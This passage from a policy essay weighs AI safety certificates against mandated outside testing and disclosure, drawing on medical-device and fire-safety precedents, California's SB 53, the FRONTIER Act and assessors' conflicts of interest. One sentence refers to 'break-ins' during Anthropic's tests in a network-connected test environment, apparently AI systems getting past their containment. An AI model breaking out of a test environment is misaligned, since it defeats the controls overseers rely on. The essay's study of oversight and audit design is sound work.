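One argument for issuing certificates soon is that the alternative is often a company's unexamined claim about itself. Even a weak test is useful to a reader who knows how weak it is. There is also a shortage of assessors, and certification could create steady work for them, leading them to hire and train more people. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Standards can also improve with use, because people find a test's flaws by using it.

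In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make the kind of structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. She also argues that the field can't develop safety standards if assessors have to rely on private judgement about private evidence.

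The history of other certificates suggests that temporary or flawed checks can be hard to replace. Congress meant the 510(k) route for medical devices to be temporary in 1976, but most devices still go through it fifty years later. British fire guidance continued to accept Class 0 cladding long after the warning signs appeared. Once companies have built their products and sales around a test, they have good reason to defend it.

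But weak tests are sometimes changed or dropped. The National Institute of Justice changed its rules for Zylon vests within about two years, and the US scheme for Common Criteria dropped its assurance levels in 2013. The institute acted quickly because it had field data and the authority to act on it without new legislation. Anyone who creates an AI certificate now should insist on the same kind of data and authority, and on a date when the test expires unless someone has shown that it works.

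The two sides also make different assumptions about readers. An early certificate does little harm and some good if buyers treat it as weak evidence, but it can be worse than no certificate if they treat it as proof, because they will then skip their own checks. There is too little evidence on professional buyers to know which they do, but the public response to seals and to FDA decisions gives some reason to worry that they will trust certificates too much.

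### Tests and disclosure without a certificate

Legislators could require companies to let assessors in, run specified tests and publish the findings, without giving anyone a certificate, a presumption of safety or a defence in court. Assessors would get the same steady work as under certification, so the argument about building assessment capacity applies equally to this approach. Courts and customers could still read the findings and decide how much weight to give them.

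California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not certify their models. The law's effect will depend on how officials carry it out. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence AI governance elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would go further by requiring leading developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

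A serious weakness of this approach is that a company could publish an alarming finding and carry on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what assessors find, so that evaluation doesn't become a "checkbox exercise". The Gujarat experiment lends some support to her view, because a regulator with real powers received the auditors' reports. A government can require a company to fix a known fault without certifying that there are no others.

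Companies may also use an assessor's name as an unofficial certificate. "Independently assessed by METR" would look reassuring on a website even if METR's report was full of concerns. Assessors could forbid companies from using their names in advertising unless the main findings and exclusions are printed alongside.

The best argument against relying on disclosure alone is that small buyers, such as a hospital with no AI specialist, may not know what to do with a list of findings. A simple pass or fail would save them time, and it would be reasonable today for some narrow questions. For example, engineers can check whether a test environment has a connection to the internet, and different engineers should get the same answer. A certificate for that one fact, valid until somebody changes the network, could have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. A certificate that a model is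 "safe" or "aligned" should wait until independent groups have measured how often the tests miss bad models and shown that different assessors reach the same verdict.

### Who gains from each proposal

Many of the people in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as *Fortune* disclosed above her article. She criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Stricter rules on these points would favour established firms like hers over new competitors, but her criticism is correct, and anyone can check it against the accord's two pages. Her commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt that accreditation is the remedy, because the evidence for that claim is weaker and her firm would benefit more directly.

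Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes making third-party oversight a permanent part of the rules for deploying US AI abroad. The consultancy already does this work for an AI computing project at KAUST, a Saudi university. It discloses this and invites readers to weigh its analysis accordingly. The head of AI at Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, told Curi that many existing evaluations lack critical components.

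The AI companies have more at stake than any of these firms. A certificate would help them sell to cautious customers, a legal reward would save them money after an accident, and a voluntary accord may put off stricter laws. They also have a legitimate interest in keeping dangerous or valuable information secret. METR doesn't take their money, but it needs their cooperation, which gives it a reason to avoid quarrelling with them. A rule that guaranteed assessors access would remove much of that pressure, because a company could no longer respond to a bad report by sending them away.
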